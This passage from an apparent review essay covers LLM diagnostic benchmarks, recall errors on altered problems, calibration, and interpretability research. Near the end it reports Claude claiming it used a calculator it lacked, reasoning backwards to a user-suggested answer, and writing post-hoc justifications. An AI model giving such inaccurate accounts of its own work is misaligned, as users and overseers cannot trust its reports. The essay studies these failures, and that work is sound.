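Tests of diagnosis on real published cases give a very different impression. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO gets a case one step at a time and must decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Within the system, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and challenge one another. According to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* that October, the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

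Park Jeong-min (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than doctors"), for the Korean news site iNews24, that the hard set had 304 cases. Without reference materials, the physicians scored only 22 per cent. Park also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. This makes 36 per cent a low standard of comparison for the hard cases, though the objection is weaker for the emergency ones. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

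A panel of models may be less prone to recall errors than a single model, but we can't tell from these results. The cases are hard mainly because the diseases are rare or the evidence is complicated, and a system that has read most of the medical literature has a large advantage on such cases. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction between rare diseases, which test unusual content, and their own questions, which test unusual reasoning. A question about a drowsy patient on a blood thinner requires no rare knowledge, but it is difficult because the model has to give up a response that is nearly always right.

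OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). But it scored 18 points below physicians on mARC-QA.

Both results can hold because atypical cases have little effect on an average. Suppose that an AI system is *g* points better than doctors on ordinary cases and *l* points worse on atypical ones, and that a share *q* of all cases are atypical. Its average lead is then

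(1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*

For o1 on mARC-QA, *l* is 18. If we assume a lead of *g* = 20 on ordinary cases, and 2 per cent of cases are atypical, the average lead is 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 18 = 19.2 points, barely below 20. The system stays ahead on average until *q*, the share of atypical cases, reaches *g*/(*g* + *l*), or 53 per cent. A hospital that had to use one or the other for every patient would be right to choose the system based on these averages, but it still wouldn't know which patients the system was likely to fail.

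### What a doctor can tell from one answer

A doctor who consults the system about a patient needs to know how reliable it is for patients like that one. The average of 83 per cent is a poor guide if something in the patient's history rules out the usual diagnosis, and the doctor can't tell from a confident reply whether the system took that history into account.

The doctor may not catch the error either, because doctors learn the same habits. On the 20 mARC-QA questions that most physicians missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on 5. Its advice could have corrected the doctor's mistake on the 11, but on the 5 it would often have supported the mistake, and the doctor might have taken the agreement as independent confirmation. The doctor couldn't tell from a single reply which group the question belonged to.

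A list of other possible diagnoses might prompt the doctor to look again, but models often don't provide a good one. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) summarises a study in which models consistently settled on a single answer too early. A model's explanation may not help much either. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) warns that plausible but incorrect reasoning may make users trust a model more instead of helping them evaluate its answer.

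The doctor would learn more by asking the question many times. Shidara and colleagues found that agreement across 15 runs was useful for deciding when a model should defer to a person, even on questions designed to mislead the model. But repeating the questions would not have exposed the five that Claude Opus 4.1 consistently got wrong, and a doctor at work normally sees only one answer.

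## Can a model tell how likely it is to be right?

A doctor could act more safely on a single answer from a model if it came with an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model will estimate this when asked, and will also rate how hard a problem looks. These judgements are useful as a warning only if they change on the problems the model is about to get wrong.

### Economics problems with a distracting passage

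In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem had a second version with an added passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't change the right answer or the method. Each model answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without one, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

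The models solved 58.7 per cent of the clean problems, and the added passage lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the passage, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. Models that think at length by default lost 11.4 points and models with no thinking mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the passage.

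The replies looked much the same with and without the passage. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the models gave one about 93 per cent of the time without the passage and 92 per cent with it. The final answer followed from the working in 86 per cent of replies without the passage and 85 per cent with it, but the share with correct reasoning fell from 58 to 46 per cent. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the working would have missed most of the additional errors.

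In a separate request, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by the rating the model gave the clean version. The last column covers cases in which a model failed the clean problem on all ten attempts.

| Difficulty rating | Solved without the passage | Solved with the passage | Loss in points | Never solved without the passage |
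| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models did much worse on the clean problems they rated hardest, so the ratings contain some information. In the two easiest groups, though, accuracy did not fall as rated difficulty rose. The overall correlation between rated difficulty and accuracy was only −0.185, where −1 would mean the ratings tracked accuracy perfectly.

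Akimitsu concludes that the passage lowers accuracy most where the model is most confident, because the loss was 17.6 points on the problems rated easiest and 6.1 on those rated hardest. The pattern may well be real, but the raw figures exaggerate it. A model that never solves a problem can't do any worse when someone adds a distraction, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest group. The link between the rating and the loss weakened when Akimitsu left these cases out, and it was no longer statistically significant when problems that a model rarely solved were left out too. As a share of the right answers, the loss was 26 per cent in the easiest group and 16 per cent in the hardest.

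The paper's title rests on weaker evidence. On average, the models rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier than the clean ones, with a *p*-value of 0.071. If the passage had no effect on the ratings, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. The difference is also tiny compared with the spread of the ratings, which had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Akimitsu acknowledges that the result is only marginally significant and says that the finding rests on its direction, not its size, but a *p*-value of 0.071 leaves the direction in doubt too.

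A difficulty rating also differs from confidence in an answer. The models rated the problems without solving them, and a model could rate a problem as easy but still give its own answer a low chance of being right.

The results better support the more modest conclusion that the models did not rate the misleading versions as noticeably harder, although they got many more of them wrong. The margin of error for the change in rating runs from about 0.4 points easier to almost exactly no change. An irrelevant passage doesn't make the economics harder, though, so a model that was rating the problem rather than its own chance of answering correctly had no reason to raise its rating.

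Adding a misleading passage also leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model that simply recalled the answer to the clean version would get the misleading version right. The errors therefore come from distraction, not recall. A solver who reasons can also mistake an irrelevant fact for a relevant one, which weakens Akimitsu's argument that the passage separates remembered patterns from real reasoning. The problems are available only on request, to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't check that the added passages are irrelevant.

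### When models reject altered versions of their own tasks

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, tried to connect a model's assessment of its own ability directly to memory. They asked four models to invent tasks at the limit of their ability in science, technology, engineering and medicine, and then to confirm that each task was feasible. Each model produced 34 tasks in each field.

The researchers made three altered versions of every task. Another AI model replaced the technical terms with related ones, a translation program put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a simple program changed the numbers by about 15 per cent. These changes were meant to keep the difficulty the same. The model that had invented the task then judged whether each altered version was feasible, and gave a brief solution if it was or an explanation if it wasn't.

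The MIRAGE score is the average share of altered versions that the model rejects:

MIRAGE = (1/*m*) × Σ (*r*ᵢ / *n*)

Here *m* is the number of original tasks, *n* is the number of altered versions of each, and *r*ᵢ is how many versions of task *i* the model rejects. Suppose a model invents two tasks, then rejects all three altered versions of the first and one of the three for the second. Its score is (3/3 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 0.67.

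GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 0.79, Mistral Large 0.58 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.46. Kale and Nadadur infer that the models had mistaken memorised solutions for an ability to reason, which inflated their first judgement. They argue that a model that could really solve the original task should also accept an equally difficult variation.

The scores don't establish this, because unstable judgements alone could make them high. The prompt specified tasks "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", where a small alteration could easily change the verdict. Suppose a model's verdict on such a task is no better than a coin toss. The study keeps only the tasks that pass, so every original counts as feasible, but about half of the altered versions will fail. The model gets a MIRAGE score of about 0.5, higher than Claude's, without remembering anything.

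Scores of 0.79 are too high to come from random guessing, but the wording of the prompts may help explain them. The prompt used to confirm the original tasks described each one as "a simple task" and required a one-word verdict. The prompt for the altered versions also asked for a solution, so a model that answered "feasible" had to produce one. Running the original tasks through the second prompt would have controlled for this difference, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

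The alterations may also have damaged some of the tasks. If a program changes every number by about 15 per cent, percentages that added up to 100 may no longer do so, and a model would be right to reject the altered task. Kale and Nadadur checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand.

They also didn't test whether the models had memorised the original tasks, or score whether the models could solve either version. Without those scores, we can't tell whether the first judgement was too confident or the second too cautious. Some of the published figures also conflict. A second measure, SKEW, records how often two versions of the same task get different verdicts. Claude's overall SKEW score is 0.32, which can't be an average of its scores in the four fields because those range from 0.36 to 0.48.

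*Mirage of Mastery* is therefore good evidence that these models' verdicts on borderline tasks were unreliable, but not that memory inflated them.

The idea behind the study is still plausible, and it would explain why recall errors come with so much confidence. If a model's confidence depends on how familiar a problem looks, it will be too high on a changed problem, which looks familiar but needs a different answer, and too low on a disguised problem, which looks new but needs only the familiar method. Such confidence would be a poor guide to accuracy. When Malek and colleagues disguised their trivial puzzles as stories about football fans and the like, all nine models did better than on the versions that resembled famous puzzles.

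A direct test would ask a model whether it had seen this exact problem before or only a similar one, then compare its reply with a separate measure of memory. *The Riddle Riddle* already provides such a measure by having models continue the original riddles word for word. If a model could continue a riddle from memory but reported that the changed version was the same riddle, it would have recognised the text but missed the change. If it reported the change and still gave the old answer, it would have detected the change but failed to use it in answering.

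### Evidence that models know something about their own answers

Models have some ability to judge how likely they are to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models trained only to predict text. When the models chose between lettered options, the probabilities they gave to the options matched how often those options were right. The match was closer for larger models.

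Kadavath and colleagues also had the models answer questions in their own words and then estimate the probability that a particular answer was true. Answers that the largest model rated as more than 50 per cent likely to be true were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Seeing five of its own attempts at a question helped it judge an answer, especially when the answers were short. But it needed worked examples to give well-calibrated probabilities, and the models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere.

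A doctor would want a warning before the model answers, and a third experiment comes closer to providing one. Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. On new trivia questions, its predictions were well calibrated.

The model's confidence scores were less reliable on other kinds of question. One measure is how often the model gives a higher score to a question it can usually answer than to one it usually can't. Guessing would succeed half the time. The figure was 86 per cent on trivia and 93 per cent on arithmetic, but 69 per cent on short programs, 62 per cent on school mathematics problems and 61 per cent on a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage. Training on more kinds of task raised the figure for school mathematics to 75 per cent, but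 it also changed the model from mostly underconfident on those problems to overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues point out that the model may have learned how hard questions are in general rather than which ones it can answer. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. This suggests the predictions were partly about the model itself.

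A model that estimates its chance of being right from how hard such questions usually are would give a high estimate for a changed problem like the altered surgeon riddle, because models nearly always solve the famous version.

The same paper gives an early example of calibration failing when a question changes. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing 20 examples. Three years later, Bedi and colleagues found that accuracy fell similarly when they removed the right answer from medical questions.

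The models from 2022 are out of date, and thinking mode seems to have made models better at judging how likely they are to be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models that reason at length state better-calibrated confidence than those that don't, even on questions that mainly test knowledge, where both kinds of model were about equally accurate. The paper attributes this to the reasoning itself, during which a model can consider alternatives, check its answer and adjust its confidence. Models without a thinking mode also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

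Longer working can lower a model's confidence only if it turns up a reason for doubt. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the thinking model explained away the rabbits' infertility, and its working became a detailed argument for the wrong answer. A confidence estimate based on that working would probably be high.

Other work from 2025 is less favourable. Akimitsu cites studies by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that models are often overconfident about material they get wrong, and one by Griot and colleagues, which concluded that models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. These findings don't contradict the more favourable ones, because a thinking model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be too sure of its mistakes.

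### Why tests reward a confident guess

Training to predict text encourages good calibration. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and the one it gives the higher probability is right 80 per cent of the time. Under the penalty of −ln *p* described at the start, if the model gives that answer a probability of 99 per cent, its average penalty is about 0.93, because the penalty is large in the one case in five where the answer is wrong. If it gives that answer a probability of 80 per cent, its average penalty drops to 0.50, the lowest it can reach.

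Later training can make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar change in their own models.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring tests makes the problem worse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know" instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I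 don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60 per cent sure can expect to lose 0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know.

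In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, to test how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. Each share of wrong answers below is the model's accuracy minus its score under a rule that deducts a point for each error.

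| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard lowered GPT-5's share of right answers by 7 points and its share of wrong answers by 30. Most users would welcome that trade, but a ranking by accuracy would put the safer version lower. Companies use such rankings to choose and advertise models, so they have a reason not to adopt the safeguard.

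Kalai and colleagues also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. All four abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better to say "I don't know" to every question. These models had some control over when to answer, but they were clearly overconfident.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from scoring. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a safeguard, not that they made the models overconfident. Other parts of later training could also harm calibration, for example if people prefer replies that sound certain. The incentives also don't fully determine what companies do. GPT-5-mini declined many SimpleQA questions and made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, although this left its accuracy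 slightly lower. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

### Doubt that a model does not have

Better scoring would encourage a model to express uncertainty, but a model may make a recall error without any uncertainty. If it assigns a 95 per cent probability to the surgeon being the boy's mother, it will answer even when a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. Its expected score, by its own estimate, is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, but it will lose nine because the answer is wrong. Having the model answer twice won't help either if both answers are "mother".

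The errors that Kalai and colleagues analyse mostly involve facts that are rare in the training text. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can be uncertain about such rare facts, and it will often give different answers if asked twice. The surgeon riddle instead causes errors because its ending appears so often in the training text.

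Good calibration on average can hide this kind of overconfidence when changed problems are rare, and correcting a model's confidence across the board won't solve this. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human preferences with a single adjustment that made all its probabilities less extreme. With two options, their adjustment turns 99 per cent into about 86 per cent whether the problem is original or changed, so it doesn't help a user decide which of two equally confident answers to distrust.

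In *The Riddle Riddle*, the models solved about 85 per cent of the originals and 51 per cent of the changed riddles. A model with those scores that always stated 85 per cent confidence would be well calibrated on the originals but 34 points too confident on the changed riddles. If it always stated 68 per cent instead, its confidence would match its overall accuracy, but would be 17 points too low on the originals and 17 points too high on the changed riddles. To warn the user, its confidence would have to fall when the decisive words change. Researchers can test for this by asking the model how sure it is of its answer to each version of a riddle.

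## What happens inside the model, and how it explains itself afterwards

If a model stays just as confident when the decisive words of a riddle change, its answers alone can't show why. Researchers have to examine the calculations inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

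A network turns text into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable copy of part of the network. The copy describes the network's activity using *features*, patterns that often match a recognisable idea, such as Texas or words with a certain rhyme. They traced how active features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to an answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they also turned features up or down in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as expected.

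The researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Claude guessed "Pickleball" when it was only continuing a sentence about the sport that "Michael Batkin" plays. When it answered the same question as an assistant, it apologised that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to a default that works roughly as follows.

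1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the starting point.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the tendency to decline.
3. A name that the model has learned a lot about, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the tendency to decline.
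4. Other features, such as those linking Jordan to his sport, then supply the answer "Basketball".

When the researchers turned up the "known" features in the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

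This is a simple form of monitoring, and Claude acts on it, so control works. But the signal tracks whether the model recognises the name, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows the fact. This fits only loosely with the idea that confidence follows familiarity, because the Karpathy question is about a fact the model lacks, whereas the prompt for a changed riddle contains the decisive fact.

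Lindsey and colleagues also think they have found only part of the mechanism. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a follow-up on a small Google model that, in Arabic, confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai. The steering still worked on this wrong answer, which fits a signal that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

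### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92. In parallel, another set uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so combining the two results gives the right answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but the trace showed no sign of it. Claude learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, so the description need not match the calculation.

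The explanation is therefore close to a recalled answer too, because it is the usual reply when someone asks how to add two numbers. It is also correct as arithmetic, so a reader who checked it would find no mistake. The same doubt applies to a model's report that it read a riddle carefully and looked for changes. In the plume task, models named one set of coefficients and used another, but that mismatch was visible in the program.

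Claude answered this sum in one word. If it had written out the steps first, the school method might have contributed to the result.

The last-digit route also shows how closely recall and reasoning can work together. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 is active in astronomical tables and in academic citations, where the model works out the year from a journal's founding date and volume number. In one citation, Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two final nines, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had probably memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and it used that fact as a step in a calculation it had probably never seen.

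A single answer can also come from both recall and reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so Claude was using the intermediate step. There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

### Is there a switch between recall and reasoning?

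Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general separation in four small open models. They recorded the internal activity just before each model began to answer, then subtracted the average for questions that mainly need memory from the average for questions that need reasoning:

*r* = (average activity on reasoning questions) − (average activity on memory questions)

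The result, *r*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. To push the model along it, they changed the activity *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *αr*

A positive *α* makes the model's activity more like its activity on reasoning questions, and a negative *α* makes it more like its activity on memory questions. Hong and colleagues used a positive *α* for reasoning questions and a negative *α* for memory questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after this adjustment.

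| Model | Reasoning questions | Memory questions | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The most relevant evidence comes from versions of the school mathematics problems with new numbers. Pushing the models towards memory lowered accuracy more on these than on the well-known originals, where a slight push helped a little. The models could probably still answer some of the originals from memory.

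To use this as a remedy, though, someone has to know whether to push the model toward recall or toward reasoning. Hong and colleagues chose according to the kind of question, but a model makes a recall error because it treats a changed problem like the original.

Another test used 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly while its internal activity was on the wrong side of the divide between recall and reasoning. Pushing the activity to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent. Accuracy could only rise because the model had answered every question wrongly, and the questions have up to ten options, so switching to another option at random would fix about one in nine. In one case, the model had reasoned that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

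Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the idea on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction sorted 99.75 per cent of them correctly. But a simple program that used only the words in each question sorted 96 per cent correctly, so the direction may largely distinguish the wording of mathematics problems from that of trivia. Hong and colleagues argue against this explanation because their direction worked across many subjects and in English and Chinese. A stricter test would compare a riddle with its changed version, since the two share nearly all their words.

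Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In that version, the direction that separated the two groups had rotated by about 63 degrees, but a recalculated direction still separated them perfectly. A monitor built on such an internal signal might therefore need recalibrating after each round of training.

Other work from 2026 shows that a signal researchers can read from a model doesn't necessarily control its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports a direction that predicted how hard a problem was, but pushing along it had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test of three supposed reasoning features in a Google model. Turning each one up lowered five of six benchmark scores and left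 the other unchanged. Neither result refutes Hong and colleagues, who studied a different direction and did change their models' accuracy, but it is important to compare their results, too, with the effect of an equally large push in a random direction.

### Removing memorised text from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, tried to separate memory from other abilities in a model's weights.

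Their method measures how sharply the penalty for wrong predictions rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. The average penalty across texts rises sharply if many of them depend on that direction, but barely changes if only one memorised passage does, even though the penalty for that passage may rise a great deal. Directions in which the average barely changes are therefore the most likely to store memorised text.

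To find them, Merullo and colleagues split a table of weights into components, each of which connects one pattern of incoming activity to one pattern of output. They estimated the curvature of each component as

*λ* × *μ*

where *μ* measures how strongly the input pattern occurs across ordinary text and *λ* how strongly the prediction penalty responds to the output pattern. They kept the components with the highest values until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and removed the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2, an open model whose training text is public.

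Before the edit, the model continued 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it continued only 3.4 per cent. Its predictions of ordinary text became somewhat worse, and its other abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
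| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one problem, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. After the edit, it wrote exactly the same working as before, including the correct expression 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This error would make sense if the model partly looks up sums, as Claude did with last digits, but the two studies examined different models. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that the flat directions may contain precise mechanisms for calculation rather than memories.

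The edit may not be a good remedy for recall errors, because the most common facts survived it best. Accuracy barely changed on questions such as which city is a country's largest, but fell by 78 per cent on questions about companies' chief executives. The model might also still recall an answer as common as "mother" after the edit. But the edit removed most famous quotations, so only a test with changed riddles could show whether it would help.

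### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A problem can look familiar because of its grammar as well as its words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can connect a topic with a grammatical pattern. In their best-known example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

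To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia, with one sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then varied the words and swapped patterns between subjects. The table shows how often the largest model gave the expected answer.

| Wording | Subject's usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
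| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The row for opposite meanings is most like a changed problem, because the sentence keeps its form while its meaning changes. In that row, the model gave the old answer as often as it did with synonyms. It rarely did so with random words, so the question about Paris doesn't illustrate the main result well. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often still gave the expected answer to complete nonsense, which overstates how often that happened in this experiment.

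The evidence is weaker for models companies had already released. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the mood of short messages fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when synonyms replaced words in the unfamiliar patterns. However, Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model will tend to score lower on lightly reworded versions of prompts it has failed, whatever caused the failure. The researchers also can't confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the prompt collection they used, and they tested no reasoning models.

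### Does the written reasoning reveal recall?

Many users can read the reasoning a model writes in thinking mode, but few can look inside the model. The written reasoning sometimes matches the calculation the model performs internally. For example, when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues could see that it took the square root of 64, as it had written.

Claude could not calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly. In one attempt, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace showed no real calculation. In another, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the working consistently led to those. Suggested answers did not change the result of the square root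 problem.

A recalled answer could direct a model's reasoning in the same way as a suggested one, as seems to have happened in the hungry lions puzzle. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models can justify an answer they have already settled on. The researchers could predict a model's answer from its internal activity before it wrote its reasoning, and could push the model towards the opposite answer. When they pushed a model into a wrong answer, it either made up support for that answer or wrote steps that didn't lead to it. Stronger pushes also caused more general errors, so some of the bad reasoning may come from damage to the model. The experiment shows that models can write such justifications, but doesn't measure how often they do so without being pushed.

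*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models depend more on a final answer or on the steps towards it. It used the changed problems from RoR-Bench, for which thinking models often give the answer to the original version. The prompts varied in how much help they gave. The averages below are for the five models tested in every condition.

| What the prompt included | Right answers |
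| --- | --- |
| The problem and its answer | 89.5% |
| Full reasoning that contained the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| The reasoning without any sentence that revealed the answer | 46.5% |
| Only the problem | 28.6% |

They also gave the models answers and steps that conflicted. The models were right 56.6 per cent of the time when given the right answer with the original problem's reasoning, and 41.4 per cent when given the original problem's answer with the right reasoning. When both came from the original problem, accuracy fell to 8.1 per cent, far below what the models managed without help. A familiar solution in the prompt can strongly mislead a model, as also happened with the worked examples in MATH-Perturb.

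Wu and colleagues conclude that models' memories are anchored mainly to answers rather than to reasoning. Their results don't establish this, because the prompt contained the answers and the models did not have to remember them. Copying a supplied answer is also easier than following an argument, for people as well as models. Even with the answer masked, the reasoning doubled accuracy, so the steps clearly helped. The models had written that reasoning after seeing the answer, so it may have been too weak to lead to the answer on its own.

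Across all ten models, only about 20 per cent of replies mentioned that the prompt had supplied the answer. The rest would look to a reader like independent derivations. Checking that the conclusion follows from the steps would not help much, as the economics problems showed.

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it recalled an answer. If it names a famous puzzle or calls the question a classic, the reader has good reason to check whether the details match the well-known version. But a model can also recall an answer without mentioning anything of the kind, so the absence of such remarks is little evidence that it reasoned to the answer.

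Models also don't often change their answer partway through. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), only 11 to 16 per cent of attempts proposed more than one distinct answer. The researchers found an internal direction related to confidence and pushed the model along it just after it had proposed an answer. Raising its confidence made it recover from wrong answers less often, while lowering it made recovery slightly more common. Doubt inside the model can therefore lead it to reconsider, but the effects were small, and raising confidence hardly changed overall accuracy. For doubt to help with a recall error, the changed detail must first produce it.

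### Finding one answer and writing another

A model may doubt an answer and still give it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes a behaviour it calls "answer thrashing". Papirus explains in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, a video about the card, that the model computes one answer but is "compelled to output another".

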